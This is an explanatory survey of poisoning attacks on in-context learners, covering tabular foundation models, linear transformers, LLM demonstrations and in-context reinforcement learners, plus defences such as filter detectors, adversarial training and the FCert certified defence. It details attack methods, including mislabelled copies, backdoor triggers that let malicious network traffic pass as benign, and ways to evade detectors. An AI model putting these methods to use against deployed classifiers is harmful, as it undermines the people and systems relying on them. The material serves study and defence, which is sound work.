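A tabular foundation model predicts a missing entry in a table, such as whether a borrower will repay, from other rows where that entry is filled in. TabPFN and TabICL are leading examples. The user supplies these labelled rows along with the unlabelled one, and the model returns a label in a single forward pass, without changing its weights. The labelled rows, called the context, are the model's support set. SNAIL adapts in much the same way.

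These models are meta-learners because each training task is a separate table. Most of the tables are synthetic. A program draws a random set of rules for how some columns influence others, then generates rows that follow those rules. The model learns to predict some rows' labels from the rest, and after enough tables it can do the same for a new, real table. An outsider has little chance to poison this stage, because the developers generate the tables themselves instead of collecting them from users or the web. Someone could still distribute a corrupted copy of the finished model, but the context is much easier to reach.

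The context can also be far larger than 25 examples. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, give a limit of 10,000 rows for the second version of TabPFN. They attacked the query rows and kept the context clean, and this cut accuracy on the positive class of a credit dataset to about 10% or less for both models. Poisoning the context seems harder, since a few rows are a tiny share of a table that size.

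### One mislabelled copy

Alparslan tested the simplest possible attack on TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3.5, which came out in September 2026. The attack overwrites randomly chosen rows of the context with copies of the row to be misclassified, each carrying the wrong label. The tests covered 30 public datasets with two classes and purely numerical features, and the contexts had 432 to 2,400 rows. One copy therefore made up 0.04% to 0.23% of the context, compared with 4% for one image in 25.

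Most datasets supplied 50 target rows, and each attack aimed at one of them. Only targets that the model had classified correctly without an attack counted, about 1,300 for each of the two models. The table gives the share of these predictions that changed to the wrong label, in percent, averaged over the datasets. It includes three conventional models trained on the same poisoned rows:

| Copies | TabICL | TabPFN | Random forest | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
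|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 65 | 99 | 52 | 2 |
| 2 | 79 | 90 | 99 | 80 | 3 |
| 3 | 94 | 97 | 99 | 93 | 5 |
| 5 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 9 |

As a control, Alparslan inserted the same copies with the correct label. Across all datasets, models and numbers of copies, this changed only one correct prediction to a wrong one, so the damage comes from the false label, not the duplication. A single correctly labelled copy fixed about 80% of the predictions that the two tabular models had got wrong.

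The results differed widely between datasets. One copy changed every prediction on a dataset of brain recordings but none on a dataset of pulsar observations, where three copies changed them all. On a simulated robot-arm dataset, three copies changed 100% of TabPFN's predictions but only 12% of TabICL's. A genuine duplicate of the target with the right label was good protection. A single copy never changed the prediction for a target that had such a duplicate, and most of the few targets that withstood five copies had at least one duplicate.

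The attack barely affected the remaining test rows, where the average AUC changed by at most 0.001. AUC, a common measure of a classifier's performance, is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive row above a random negative one.

Alparslan considers the attack easiest for someone who records the outcomes of past cases and also submits an application, such as a loan clerk applying for a loan. Some systems give the model only the rows that most resemble the query, and these would be certain to include an exact copy of the query.

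### How one row can outweigh thousands

In a Prototypical Network with 1,200 rows per class, a mislabelled copy would have almost no effect, because it would shift one class average by about a thousandth of the distance between the copy and that average. The two tabular models are vulnerable because the context also influences how they represent the query and how much weight they give each row.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) worked out simple rules that reproduce most of the models' predictions. At its final layer, TabICLv2 behaves much like a Prototypical Network and usually gives the query the label of the class with the nearest average. An earlier version of TabPFN takes a weighted vote of the context rows, with most of the weight on a few of them.

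Alparslan found that in TabICL the attack hardly moved the class averages but turned the target's own feature vector towards the wrong class, as can also happen in Simple CNAPs. Before the attack, about one of the target's 25 nearest genuine neighbours had the wrong label. After one copy was added, about 21 did for targets whose predictions changed.

In TabPFN the vote itself can be measured. Among targets that one copy was enough to misclassify, the wrong label had 11% of the weight before the attack. The copy then received 31% on average. If it had simply taken this share from all the other rows in proportion, the wrong label would have ended up with

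0.31 + 0.69 × 0.11 = 0.39

which is not enough to win. But the genuine rows of the wrong class also gained weight, from 11% to 45%, and this took the total to about three quarters. With three copies, the copies alone held 72%, enough to decide the vote without help.

Alparslan did not intervene in the models' internal processing, so these measurements describe what happens inside the models but do not establish the cause. They do show that a false row helps an attacker beyond its direct effect on the prediction, because it also changes how the model treats genuine rows.

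Alparslan argues that the models reason soundly from forged evidence. An exact copy of the target is the most relevant evidence a row can provide about it. The models respond to the copy's label and to the number of copies, and they also give weight to genuine duplicates that support the other label. But how much a single contradictory row should count depends on how often labels in the table are wrong. In a table with many recording errors, changing a confident prediction because of one row could be a mistake even without an attacker.

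### Triggers and attacks on overall accuracy

A backdoor works on many rows instead of one. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) planted one in models that classify network traffic as benign or malicious. The context had 2,000 rows, half from each class. The attacker set selected features of a few rows to ten standard deviations above average and labelled those rows benign. Malicious traffic with the same extreme values should then pass as benign.

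With ten such rows, the backdoor worked on 95.9% of triggered malicious rows for TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% for TabICL on CIC-IDS2017, a standard collection of network traffic. On a second collection, which covers smart devices infected with malware, the figures were 100% and 99.7%. Accuracy on ordinary CIC-IDS2017 traffic remained above 99.8% even with 400 poisoned rows. A value ten standard deviations from the average is a strong signal to a model, unlike the simple triggers that failed on 25-image support sets. But an operator could also easily notice it, and the attacker would have to generate real traffic with those values.

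Relabelling malicious rows as benign, without a trigger, had much less effect. At a 10% rate, both models stayed above 99% accuracy on CIC-IDS2017. At 20%, TabPFN-2.5 was 98.9% accurate, while TabICL fell to 88.2%. Scattering false labels is therefore an inefficient way to attack these models, although a single false label in the right place can decide one prediction.

Nassiri and colleagues also tested an attacker who can only choose genuine, correctly labelled rows. The attacker filled up to 20% of the context with the rows closest to the opposite class. Accuracy did not systematically decline, even on the test rows nearest the boundary. The worst natural photographs did much more damage, but the search for them was guided by the victim's own accuracy. Nassiri and colleagues ranked rows by distance alone, left at least 1,600 other rows in place and used tasks that the models solved almost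 perfectly. Their result rules out one simple strategy, but a search guided by the model's errors could still do better.

Biloš and colleagues aimed at overall accuracy on 24 datasets. They designed some attacks around the way the models make predictions, and tested three models: TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra, which also uses a weighted vote. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Attack on the context | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | Mitra |
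|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the labels of the rows closest on average to all others ("hub poison") | −3.7 | −3.3 | −2.8 |
| Add falsely labelled rows at class centres | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Add falsely labelled rows near the boundary | −1.7 | −1.2 | −1.5 |
| Replace each value with its rank in its column | −8.0 | −10.1 | −0.4 |
| Change the scale of the main directions of variation | −8.3 | −5.0 | −8.9 |

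The last two attacks do the most harm, but they transform the whole table, so they show more about how the models work than about what an outsider could do with a few rows. The change to ranks has little effect on Mitra because it already converts values to quantiles. Even the label attack designed around the models' mechanisms lowered performance by less than 4 points. An attacker with a few false rows is therefore more likely to control particular predictions than to ruin the classifier, which is nearly the reverse of what happens with 25-image support sets.

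### Compared with models trained on the same rows

The comparison in Alparslan doesn't support the general claim that learning from the context makes tabular foundation models unusually fragile. One false copy changed almost every prediction of a random forest, about half of CatBoost's and almost none of logistic regression's.

The random forest fails because most of its trees train on the false copy. Each of its 100 decision trees trains on a random resample of the rows, and a given row appears in about 63% of the resamples. The trees keep splitting until every leaf contains a single label. The target has the same features as the false copy, so a tree trained on the copy puts the target in the same leaf and gives it the wrong label. About 63 of the 100 trees therefore vote for the wrong label. A genuine duplicate of the target prevents this, because no split can separate it from the false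 copy. All 16 targets that withstood one false copy in the random forest had such a duplicate.

Logistic regression fits one linear boundary to the whole table, and a single row among thousands hardly moves it. The false copy typically changed the predicted probability by 0.003. However, logistic regression was less accurate on clean data, with an average AUC of 0.885, compared with 0.958 for TabICL and 0.962 for TabPFN.

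CatBoost, a widely used method that combines many small decision trees, matched TabICL's average but failed on different datasets. One copy often worked on largely the same datasets for TabICL and TabPFN (a rank correlation of 0.80), but their rankings correlated only weakly with CatBoost's (0.10 and 0.21). An operator choosing between CatBoost and TabICL therefore needs to test both on the table in question rather than rely on the averages. The percentages also depend on the settings. All the models used their defaults, and a random forest with larger leaves would probably resist a single copy better. The choice of datasets also favours the tabular models, because Alparslan included only those that TabICL and TabPFN both classified well.

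Biloš and colleagues made a similar comparison for attacks on overall accuracy, using a small neural network trained from scratch on each poisoned context. Hub poison and the change to ranks hurt TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 substantially more than this network. Adding falsely labelled rows hurt the network at least as much as it hurt those two models. The models built to learn from context are therefore more fragile only when an attack exploits how they compare rows.

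The backdoor never worked on XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, in Nassiri and colleagues' test. This result doesn't help to settle the question, because XGBoost had trained entirely on clean data. It shows only that the trigger does not fool a clean XGBoost model. Nassiri and colleagues mention earlier research that planted strong backdoors in XGBoost through its training data.

A clearer difference is timing. A false row can affect a conventional model only when someone retrains it, and developers often check the data first. If a tabular foundation model reads a table that people are still editing, the attacker can wait until they know the target, insert the copy, and delete it right after the prediction. Unless the operator records the context used for each prediction, nobody may be able to explain the model's answer later.

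### Forcing any prediction from a linear transformer

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, proved how much a single example can do in a very simple model. They studied a transformer with one layer of linear attention, trained on many regression tasks in which each label is a weighted sum of the features. Such a model learns to imitate one step of gradient descent on the examples in its context. For M examples (x_i, y_i) and a query x_q, its prediction has the form

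ŷ = (1/M) × (sum over i of y_i · x_iᵀΓx_q)

where Γ is a matrix fixed by the earlier training. The attacker wants the prediction to be y_bad and may replace one example. Write S for the sum over the examples left alone. With any features x_adv for which x_advᵀΓx_q is not zero, the attacker can solve for the label:

y_adv = (M · y_bad − S) / (x_advᵀΓx_q)

The attacker can also keep an ordinary non-zero label and solve for the features. One altered example can therefore force any prediction at every stage of the model's training.

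The theorem puts no limit on the size of the change to an example, and the altered example may be so extreme that a simple check on the range of values would catch it. Suppose there is one feature, Γ is 1 and the correct rule is y = 2x. If the context has two examples at (1, 2) and two at (−1, −2), the prediction for x = 1 is 8/4 = 2. To change this to −10, the attacker can keep one example's feature at 1 and set its label to −46, because (6 − 46)/4 = −10. With 40 examples, the label would have to be −478. An attacker in a two-class problem can't use such labels and would have to alter the features.

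Anwar and colleagues point out that ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a line, has a similar weakness to transformers, because it doesn't identify and discard outliers either.

They also used gradients to attack larger transformers with the same design as GPT-2, which learned from 40 examples with 20 features each. Changing the features of one example was enough to bring the prediction close to the attacker's target, but changing only labels generally required several examples. Adding layers gave no consistent protection. Longer contexts weakened the attack when the number of altered examples stayed the same, but not when their share of the context stayed the same. The share therefore seems to matter most here, whereas the number mattered in the experiments on poisoned training documents.

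Even in this simple setting, attacks transferred poorly between larger models. They transferred well across transformers of three and six layers, but less well as the models grew, even when two models differed only in their random seed. The formula for the one-layer model raised the larger models' errors without producing the prediction the attacker wanted. A false copy of the target row avoids the problem, because the attacker can construct it without a surrogate model.

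*On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) analyses an attack much closer to copying. The context contains repeated examples that resemble the query but have the opposite label. In the analysis, the prediction depends on what the model has already learned and what the false examples imply, and the outcome is determined mainly by the number of examples. Language models often have strong prior knowledge of a task, whereas a tabular model has little information about a particular table until it processes the rows.

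### Examples for language models

Users often teach a language model a task by putting a few worked examples, called demonstrations, in the prompt. For instance, five film reviews labelled positive or negative may precede the review to be classified. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that poisons the collection these demonstrations come from. The attacker keeps the labels and makes small changes to the text: up to five words replaced by synonyms, five characters replaced, or five tokens (words or fragments of words) added at the end.

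Text can't change by a tiny amount in a chosen direction, so the attacker can't follow a gradient as with pixels. The attacker also doesn't know the victim's queries. He and colleagues therefore aimed at the model's internal state. Let h_l(x) be the vector at layer l for the last token of a prompt containing the example x, scaled to length 1. The attack looks for an altered example x′ that solves

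maximise over x′: the smallest value, over all layers l, of ‖h_l(x) − h_l(x′)‖

The attacker maximises the smallest change across the layers so that the disturbance reaches all of them. The search picks the words or characters whose removal disturbs the model most, then tries replacements for them one at a time. When the attack adds tokens, the search chooses them one at a time.

The results on SST2, a collection of film-review sentences, were as follows, in percent. All the demonstrations came from a fully poisoned collection, and the attacker computed the changes on Llama2-7B:

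| Model | Clean | Random labels | Synonyms | Characters | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 88.6 | 82.1 | 18.5 | 26.8 | 20.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 93.8 | 89.7 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4 | 95.1 | 92.5 | 81.5 | 86.1 | 82.3 |

Llama2's accuracy after the attack, 18.5%, is suspiciously low. With only two classes, a model that had learned nothing would score around 50%. A model could score 18.5% by consistently swapping the labels, but it would still have to distinguish the classes, and nothing in the attack encourages a swap. More likely, the disturbed model often produced something other than the two labels, which would count as an error. That is still a failure, but a user would notice it immediately, so an assessor should count invalid answers separately from wrong ones.

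Random labels did little harm on this task, which fits the idea that the model can already recognize a positive review. The effect depends on the task, however. He et al. write that random labels lowered accuracy by less than 7%, but in their results Llama2's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 43.6% when it sorted tweets into four emotions. GPT-4 lost only about 3 points on the same task.

An attacker who controls only part of the collection can still lower accuracy. With Llama2 on SST2, poisoning 10% of the examples reduced accuracy by over 7%, and poisoning 20% reduced it by 15%. When 10% of the collection is poisoned, a random choice of five demonstrations includes at least one poisoned example 41% of the time. A poisoned demonstration therefore often fails to cause an error, but it causes enough of them to lower average accuracy.

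GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost about 10 points on average across five tasks. These models were larger, and the attacker had no access to their internals, so the experiment can't separate the effects of size and limited access. All these models are now several generations old. The results show that small changes to correctly labelled demonstrations can harm a model, but they are a poor guide to how much such changes would harm a current one.

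### Rewards as examples

An in-context reinforcement learner chooses actions based on a record of its past actions and their rewards. Its weights stay fixed, and each new action and reward joins the record as another example. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) studies an attacker who falsifies some of the rewards the learner observes. Unlike the attack on meta-training rewards described earlier, this one occurs after meta-training and affects only the current task.

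Their simplest task is a bandit problem, named after slot machines. On each of 500 turns, the learner pulls one of five arms, whose average payouts lie between 0 and 1. The attacker falsifies the reward on about 40% of the turns by adding an offset that depends on the arm. The vector of offsets is supposed to have a length of at most 3. An attacker who uses the full 3 on the best arm can make its average reward look 1.2 lower, which is more than the whole range of true average payouts.

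The learner under attack was the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which learns during meta-training to predict the best action from a record of earlier ones. To make it more robust, Sasnauskas and colleagues continued its training while a separate attacker for each of 200 tasks learned to mislead it. They measured regret, the total reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm. Pulling arms at random would cost about 167. The comparison includes three conventional algorithms, one of which, crUCB, discards extreme rewards to resist corruption:

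| Learner | No attack | Random offsets | Attack trained against this learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| DPT trained against attackers | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 38.1 | 88.1 |
| crUCB | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |

Even without the extra training, DPT did better than the conventional algorithms when each faced an attack designed for it. But it did worse than they did on a second kind of bandit problem, in which the ten arms' payouts depend on shared features. Its regret there was 71.4, about twice that of the conventional algorithms, while the version trained against attackers had a regret of 2.5. As with tables, learning from context doesn't make a system consistently more or less fragile than the alternatives.

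Training against attackers helped a great deal. Sasnauskas and colleagues plausibly suggest that a meta-learner learns which rewards are normal for its tasks, so it can learn to discount implausible ones. But random offsets did more damage (38.7) than the attack trained against the improved model (24.2), so 24.2 is not a worst case. Training the attackers had evidently failed to find stronger attacks within the same limit. Random offsets spread over five arms may be harder to recognise as false than one very large offset.

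The protection also depended on the kind of attacker used in training. When the attacker could adjust to the learner's earlier actions, regret for the model trained against fixed offsets rose from 22.8 to 88.1. Training against adaptive attackers reduced this to 37.1, but raised regret without an attack from 13.8 to 21.3. In a small grid world where the learner had to find the more valuable of two goals, training against attackers raised the reward under attack from about 144 to 242, but lowered the reward without an attack from 307 to 267.

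The method also requires knowing the best action for each training task. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced the best action with the second-best 30% of the time, regret in the first bandit problem rose from 24.2 to 41.2 under attack and from 13.0 to 25.9 without an attack.

Anwar and colleagues found a similar benefit for transformers that learn regression from context. Training with three altered examples could make the models much more robust, even to attacks that altered seven. This training reduced accuracy only a little when the attacker altered features, and moderately more when the attacker altered labels. Adding it at the end worked about as well as using it from the start, so a developer could apply it to an existing model. However, these were linear problems with a known distribution of tasks, which makes it unusually easy for a model to learn what unaltered examples look like.

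## Filtering out poisoned examples and training against them

A user can check a support set for poisoned examples before the system adapts to it. A developer can instead train the meta-learner on poisoned support sets so that it learns to adapt well despite them. Both approaches assume that the meta-learner is sound, an assumption that the matching-network defence against backdoored shared models does not make.

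### Comparing a class with a filtered copy of itself

In 2020 Tan and colleagues published what they believed was the first detector for poisoned support sets. They built it to catch their own attack, which alters all five images of one class. They tested the detector more widely in 2021 in *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers*.

The attack gives poisoned images a shared false signal, so they resemble each other more than real members of the class do, and none looks out of place. In the 2021 tests, a Prototypical Network on miniImageNet recognised a clean support image from the other four in its class 67.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% when projected gradient ascent had altered all five. Recognising all five images this way is a warning sign, but a poor test for poisoning. On photographs of birds, the network recognised 84.3% of clean images, so about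 43% of clean sets would have all five recognised if the results were independent.

The detector tests how well the resemblance survives a filter:

1. Set aside one of the class's n support images at random as a mock query.
2. Let the classifier score the mock query, using the other n − 1 images as the support set for that class.
3. Pass those n − 1 images through a filter and score the same, unfiltered mock query again.
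4. Add up the absolute differences between the two sets of scores, and flag the class if the total exceeds a threshold T.

In symbols, with h for the classifier's scores, r for the filter, and S_aux and Q_aux for the two parts of the class's support set:

U_adv = ‖h(r(S_aux), Q_aux) − h(S_aux, Q_aux)‖₁

A good filter barely changes clean images but removes much of a perturbation. The filtered images then no longer match the poisoned mock query.

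Suppose that an image's score for a class is its average similarity to the class's support images, and that the scores for other classes stay the same. U_adv is then the change in this average. The similarities below are made up:

| Support set | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Average | U_adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, before filter | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | |
| Clean, after | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
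| All five altered, before | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.95 | |
| All five altered, after | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Only image 1 altered, before | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.55 | |
| Only image 1 altered, after | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.07 |

With a threshold of 0.05, the detector passes the clean set and flags the other two. But if the single altered image is drawn as the mock query, which happens one time in five, the filter acts only on clean images, U_adv stays near zero and the detector misses the attack. Averaging U_adv over all five choices of mock query gives about (4 × 0.07 + 0)/5 = 0.056, just above the threshold.

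Tan and colleagues' best filter was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained only to reproduce pixels detected poison badly, so they also trained it to preserve the feature vector that the few-shot classifier computes from the image. This training needs access to the classifier's feature extractor and clean images, but no poisoned ones. A simpler filter replaces each pixel with the median of a 2 × 2 neighbourhood.

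### Detection scores and false alarms

The two papers report AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used for tabular models. Here it is the chance that a random poisoned set has a higher U_adv than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Besides Prototypical Networks, the tests covered RelationNet, which uses a small network to judge how similar two images are, and the Cross-Attention Network (CAN), which picks out the relevant parts of both images before comparing them. All tasks were 5-way 5-shot. The results for the strongest version of each attack were:

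| Classifier and images | Gradient ascent: autoencoder | Gradient ascent: median | Carlini–Wagner: autoencoder | Carlini–Wagner: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelationNet, miniImageNet | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.979 | 0.936 |
| RelationNet, birds | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.974 | 0.899 |
| CAN, miniImageNet | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.963 |
| CAN, birds | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| Prototypical Networks, miniImageNet | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.945 |
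| Prototypical Networks, birds | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.942 | 0.929 |

The autoencoder also did well when the limit on gradient ascent fell from 12/255 to 3/255. Other filters were unreliable. Adding random noise gave scores from 0.007 to 0.998, and reducing the number of colour levels gave 0.057 to 0.999. A score far below 0.5 means that poisoned sets changed less than clean ones, so the detector would work if it flagged small changes instead of large ones. But whether it should flag small or large changes depended on the classifier, and a user who has never seen the attack can't know which to choose.

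Tan and colleagues also tried counting how often the filtered images gave the mock query the wrong label. With the median filter on Prototypical Networks, this count had an AUROC between 0.000 and 0.004. Even after filtering, poisoned images therefore still helped the model classify each other more accurately than clean images did. The median filter weakens the false signal enough for U_adv to detect the change, but evidently leaves much of it in place, so cleaning a support set with the filter and then learning from the result would be risky.

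Neither paper reports how many clean sets the detector flags at a fixed threshold. In a footnote, Tan and colleagues suggest setting T on clean support sets to give a chosen rate of false alarms, such as 5%. The AUROC then limits how many poisoned sets can slip through:

share missed ≤ (1 − AUROC) / false-alarm rate

A detector with an AUROC of 0.999 misses at most about 2% of poisoned sets at a false-alarm rate of 5%. With an AUROC of 0.942, the formula gives no useful upper limit on the miss rate, although the real rate may be low.

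A 5% false-alarm rate also produces many false alarms per task, because the detector checks each class separately. If the checks are independent, 23% of clean five-way tasks will raise at least one alarm. If one class in 1,000 is poisoned, there will be about 50 false alarms for every real one. A user with plenty of cat photographs can replace a flagged set, but a dermatologist with only five images of a rare lesion has no replacements.

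The false-alarm rate may also rise on unfamiliar kinds of images. The test classes were new to the autoencoder, but they came from the same collections as its training images. An autoencoder trained on everyday objects might reconstruct skin lesions poorly, which would change the scores of clean sets too. A user would then have to reset T using clean images from the new field, but few-shot users have few such images.

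The detector works less well when the attacker alters only one of the five images, as in the made-up table. The 2021 paper tested this case on CAN and found that detection still worked reasonably well and that the attack did much less harm.

The method fails with one image per class, because setting aside the mock query leaves no support images. A user could instead compare the image with its own filtered copy. Detectors for evasion attacks used the median filter in roughly this way on individual test images, but Tan and colleagues did not try this comparison on one-shot support sets.

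### An attacker who knows about the filter

In all these tests, the attacker knew the few-shot classifier completely but took no account of the detector. An informed attacker would add the detector's statistic to the objective:

maximise over S′: L(F(x; f_θ(S′)), y) − λ · U_adv(S′)

Here λ sets how much damage the attacker will give up to avoid detection. The autoencoder is an ordinary network, so the attacker can compute gradients through it. Choosing the mock query at random offers little protection, because there are only five choices and the attacker can average over them.

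To evade the detector, the attacker needs a perturbation that the filter doesn't remove. In the made-up table, the detector would accept the fully poisoned set if filtering lowered the average similarity from 0.95 to 0.91 instead of 0.45. Five images of 96 × 96 pixels give the attacker 138,240 colour values to adjust, and the detector reduces them to a single number. That seems like enough freedom to find such a perturbation, though it may do less damage. Nobody seems to have published an attempt, so the high detection scores apply only to attackers who don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it.

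Earlier defences give little reason for optimism. Goldblum and colleagues note that later attacks badly compromised DefenseGAN, which replaces a suspicious image with the closest one an image generator can produce. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) cites papers from 2017 to 2020 in which stronger attacks circumvented defences against altered inputs. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* lists similar work in which stronger poisoning attacks broke defences that clean the training data.

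Cleaning images can fail in few-shot learning even when the attacker doesn't know about the defense. On 5-way 5-shot CIFAR-FS tasks, Goldblum and colleagues tried to protect R2D2 from evasion with DefenseGAN and, separately, with a method that removes noise and then sharpens the image. Accuracy on attacked images rose from 0% to 28.1% with DefenseGAN and 23.0% with the other method, but accuracy on clean images fell from 82.8% to 35.2% with both.

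Filters also can't fix the damaging photographs that Agarwal and colleagues found, because these are natural images with nothing to remove. A provable guarantee avoids the contest between attacker and defender for attacks within a stated budget, because it holds even if the attacker knows everything about the data and the model, as Lai and colleagues assume.

### Training on poisoned support sets

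In the abstract of their 2021 workshop paper, Oldewage and colleagues proposed a form of adversarial training that they said "significantly improves robustness" to both poisoning and evasion. The abstract gives no figure for the gain or for the loss in clean accuracy. Their 2022 paper on the same attack reports no results for adversarial training and leaves the problem of robustness for future work. The claim is therefore weak evidence that such training works.

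The idea itself is straightforward. For each practice task, the developers would run the joint support attack, let the meta-learner adapt to the poisoned set, and adjust θ to reduce the errors on clean queries:

minimise over θ: the average over tasks of [ max over S′ of L(F(x; f_θ(S′)), y) ]

The best-documented alternative is adversarial querying, which Goldblum and colleagues designed against evasion. The system adapts to a clean support set, the developers perturb the queries to raise the loss, and they adjust θ to classify the perturbed queries correctly:

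minimise over θ: the average over tasks of [ max over δ of L(F(x + δ; f_θ(S)), y) ]

Goldblum and colleagues also tried perturbing both the queries and the support images. Their results on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, in percent, were as follows. The support sets were clean in every test:

| System and training | Clean queries | Attacked queries |
|---|---|---|
| MAML, ordinary training | 60.3 | 0.0 |
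| MAML, perturbed queries | 33.5 | 23.1 |
| MAML, perturbed queries and support images | 30.0 | 22.6 |
| R2D2, ordinary training | 73.0 | 0.0 |
| R2D2, perturbed queries | 57.9 | 31.5 |

Adversarial querying lowered R2D2's clean accuracy by about 15 points and MAML's by 27. Perturbing the support images as well did not help on miniImageNet and hurt on Omniglot, where MAML's accuracy on attacked queries was 77.7%, compared with 95.9% after adversarial querying and 82.3% after ordinary training.

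Goldblum and colleagues never attacked the support set at test time, so these results don't show that training on perturbed support images fails against poisoning. They rejected perturbing only the support images, reasoning that this would maximise accuracy on clean queries when they wanted accuracy on attacked ones. That objection doesn't apply to poisoning, where the defender wants accuracy on clean queries.

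Adversarial querying could still help against poisoning in a Prototypical Network. Suppose no permitted change to an image can move its feature vector by more than d. If a poisoner alters one of the five images in every class, each prototype moves by at most d/5. A query keeps its label as long as every wrong prototype is further away than the right one by more than 2d/5. An evasion attacker can move the query itself by d, so the same guarantee would require a gap of more than 2d. Training that makes d smaller should therefore protect against both attacks. The argument doesn't carry over to MAML, which changes the feature extractor as it adapts. An assessor could test whether adversarial querying helps by running the joint support attack on a Prototypical Network trained with it. Nobody seems to have published that experiment.

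Adversarial querying was tested more demandingly than the detector, though only against evasion. The attacker had full access to the trained system, and there was no hidden filter to discover. Giving the attack 20 random starting points instead of one lowered R2D2's accuracy only from 31.5% to 30.3%.

The developers must know in advance roughly how the attacker will behave, including the limit ε. They must also be able to repeat the meta-training, which a user of a public extractor such as CLIP usually can't do. Adversarial querying increased training time by about 40% for Prototypical Networks and almost fivefold for MetaOptNet. Training MAML on the joint support attack would take longer still, because every round of the attack repeats the adaptation.

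Adversarial training is possible with one example per class, but it may achieve very little. On one-shot miniImageNet tasks, adversarial querying lowered R2D2's clean accuracy from 55.2% to 37.9%. Accuracy on attacked queries was 20.6%, about the same as guessing, compared with 32.3% on CIFAR-FS. Training on the worst natural images did not help because the protection did not extend to new classes.

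### Newer defences

Most later work on robust few-shot image classifiers still focuses on evasion. *Adversarially Robust Few shot Learning via Parameter Co distillation* (2024) divides the field into methods that learn to compare support and query images across many tasks and those that learn a fixed set of classes. It measures robustness on altered queries.

*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) offers a defence that works with a single support image. The detector learns what normal items look like from a few photographs. For each photograph, the defender trains the detector on four noisy copies and one adversarially altered copy. On one of two collections, the AUROC with one photograph was 96.4% on clean images and 65.1% under attack, compared with 98.2% and 82.6% with eight photographs. However, the defender used the same ε as the attacker,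 and any poison in the original photographs would carry over into the copies.

The best evidence for training against poison comes from Sasnauskas and colleagues, who trained in-context reinforcement learners against attackers. During training, the learner chooses its actions based on a record with falsified rewards, while the attacker learns from a record of the true ones. Unlike the detector, these learners also faced attackers trained specifically to beat them, although that training did not always find the most damaging attack.

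## Predictions that provably survive a few poisoned examples

A certified defence comes with a proof that no alteration within a stated limit can change a given prediction. In 2024 Wang and colleagues published FCert, apparently the first such defence against poisoned support sets. It classifies much as a Prototypical Network does, but uses a trimmed average, which a few altered examples can shift by only a limited amount.

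### Dropping the extreme distances

FCert needs a fixed feature extractor, such as CLIP, and K support examples per class. It classifies a query as follows:

1. For one class, measure the distance from the query's feature vector to that of each support example, and sort the distances so that d₁ is the smallest and d_K the largest.
2. Discard the K′ smallest and the K′ largest distances.
3. Average the rest to get the class's robust distance, R.
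4. Do the same for every class, and choose the class with the smallest R.

R = (d_(K′+1) + … + d_(K−K′)) / (K − 2K′)

The user chooses K′, which can be at most (K − 1)/2, rounded down, so that at least one distance remains. With five shots and K′ = 2, only the median distance remains.

Suppose the predicted class has distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and its closest rival has 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The plain averages are 3 and 8. An attacker who replaces the example at distance 1 with one at distance 30 raises the first average to 8.8, so the rival wins. With K′ = 1, FCert discards 30 and 2 and averages 3, 4 and 5 to get 4, so the prediction stands.

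### The worst an attacker can do

Now let the attacker alter any T examples of a class in any way, so that T of the distances can take any value. To raise R as far as possible, the attacker should replace the T smallest distances with values at least as large as d_K. Wang and colleagues prove this with an exchange argument. If an attack changes a large distance and leaves a smaller one alone, changing the smaller one instead never lowers R. Going beyond d_K gains nothing either, as long as T is no larger than K′, because FCert discards those values. The attack therefore shifts the range of distances that FCert averages by T places:

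highest possible R = (d_(K′+1+T) + … + d_(K−K′+T)) / (K − 2K′)

By the same argument in reverse, the attacker lowers a rival's R most by replacing its T largest distances with small ones:

lowest possible R = (d_(K′+1−T) + … + d_(K−K′−T)) / (K − 2K′)

The prediction is safe if the highest possible R of the predicted class is below the lowest possible R of every rival. The largest T for which this holds is the certified poisoning size, T*. In the example, with T altered examples in each class, the bounds are:

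| K′ | T | Predicted class, highest R | Rival, lowest R | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (3 + 4 + 5)/3 = 4 | (6 + 7 + 8)/3 = 7 | Stands |
| 1 | 2 | No limit | No useful limit | No guarantee |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | Stands |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 | Stands |

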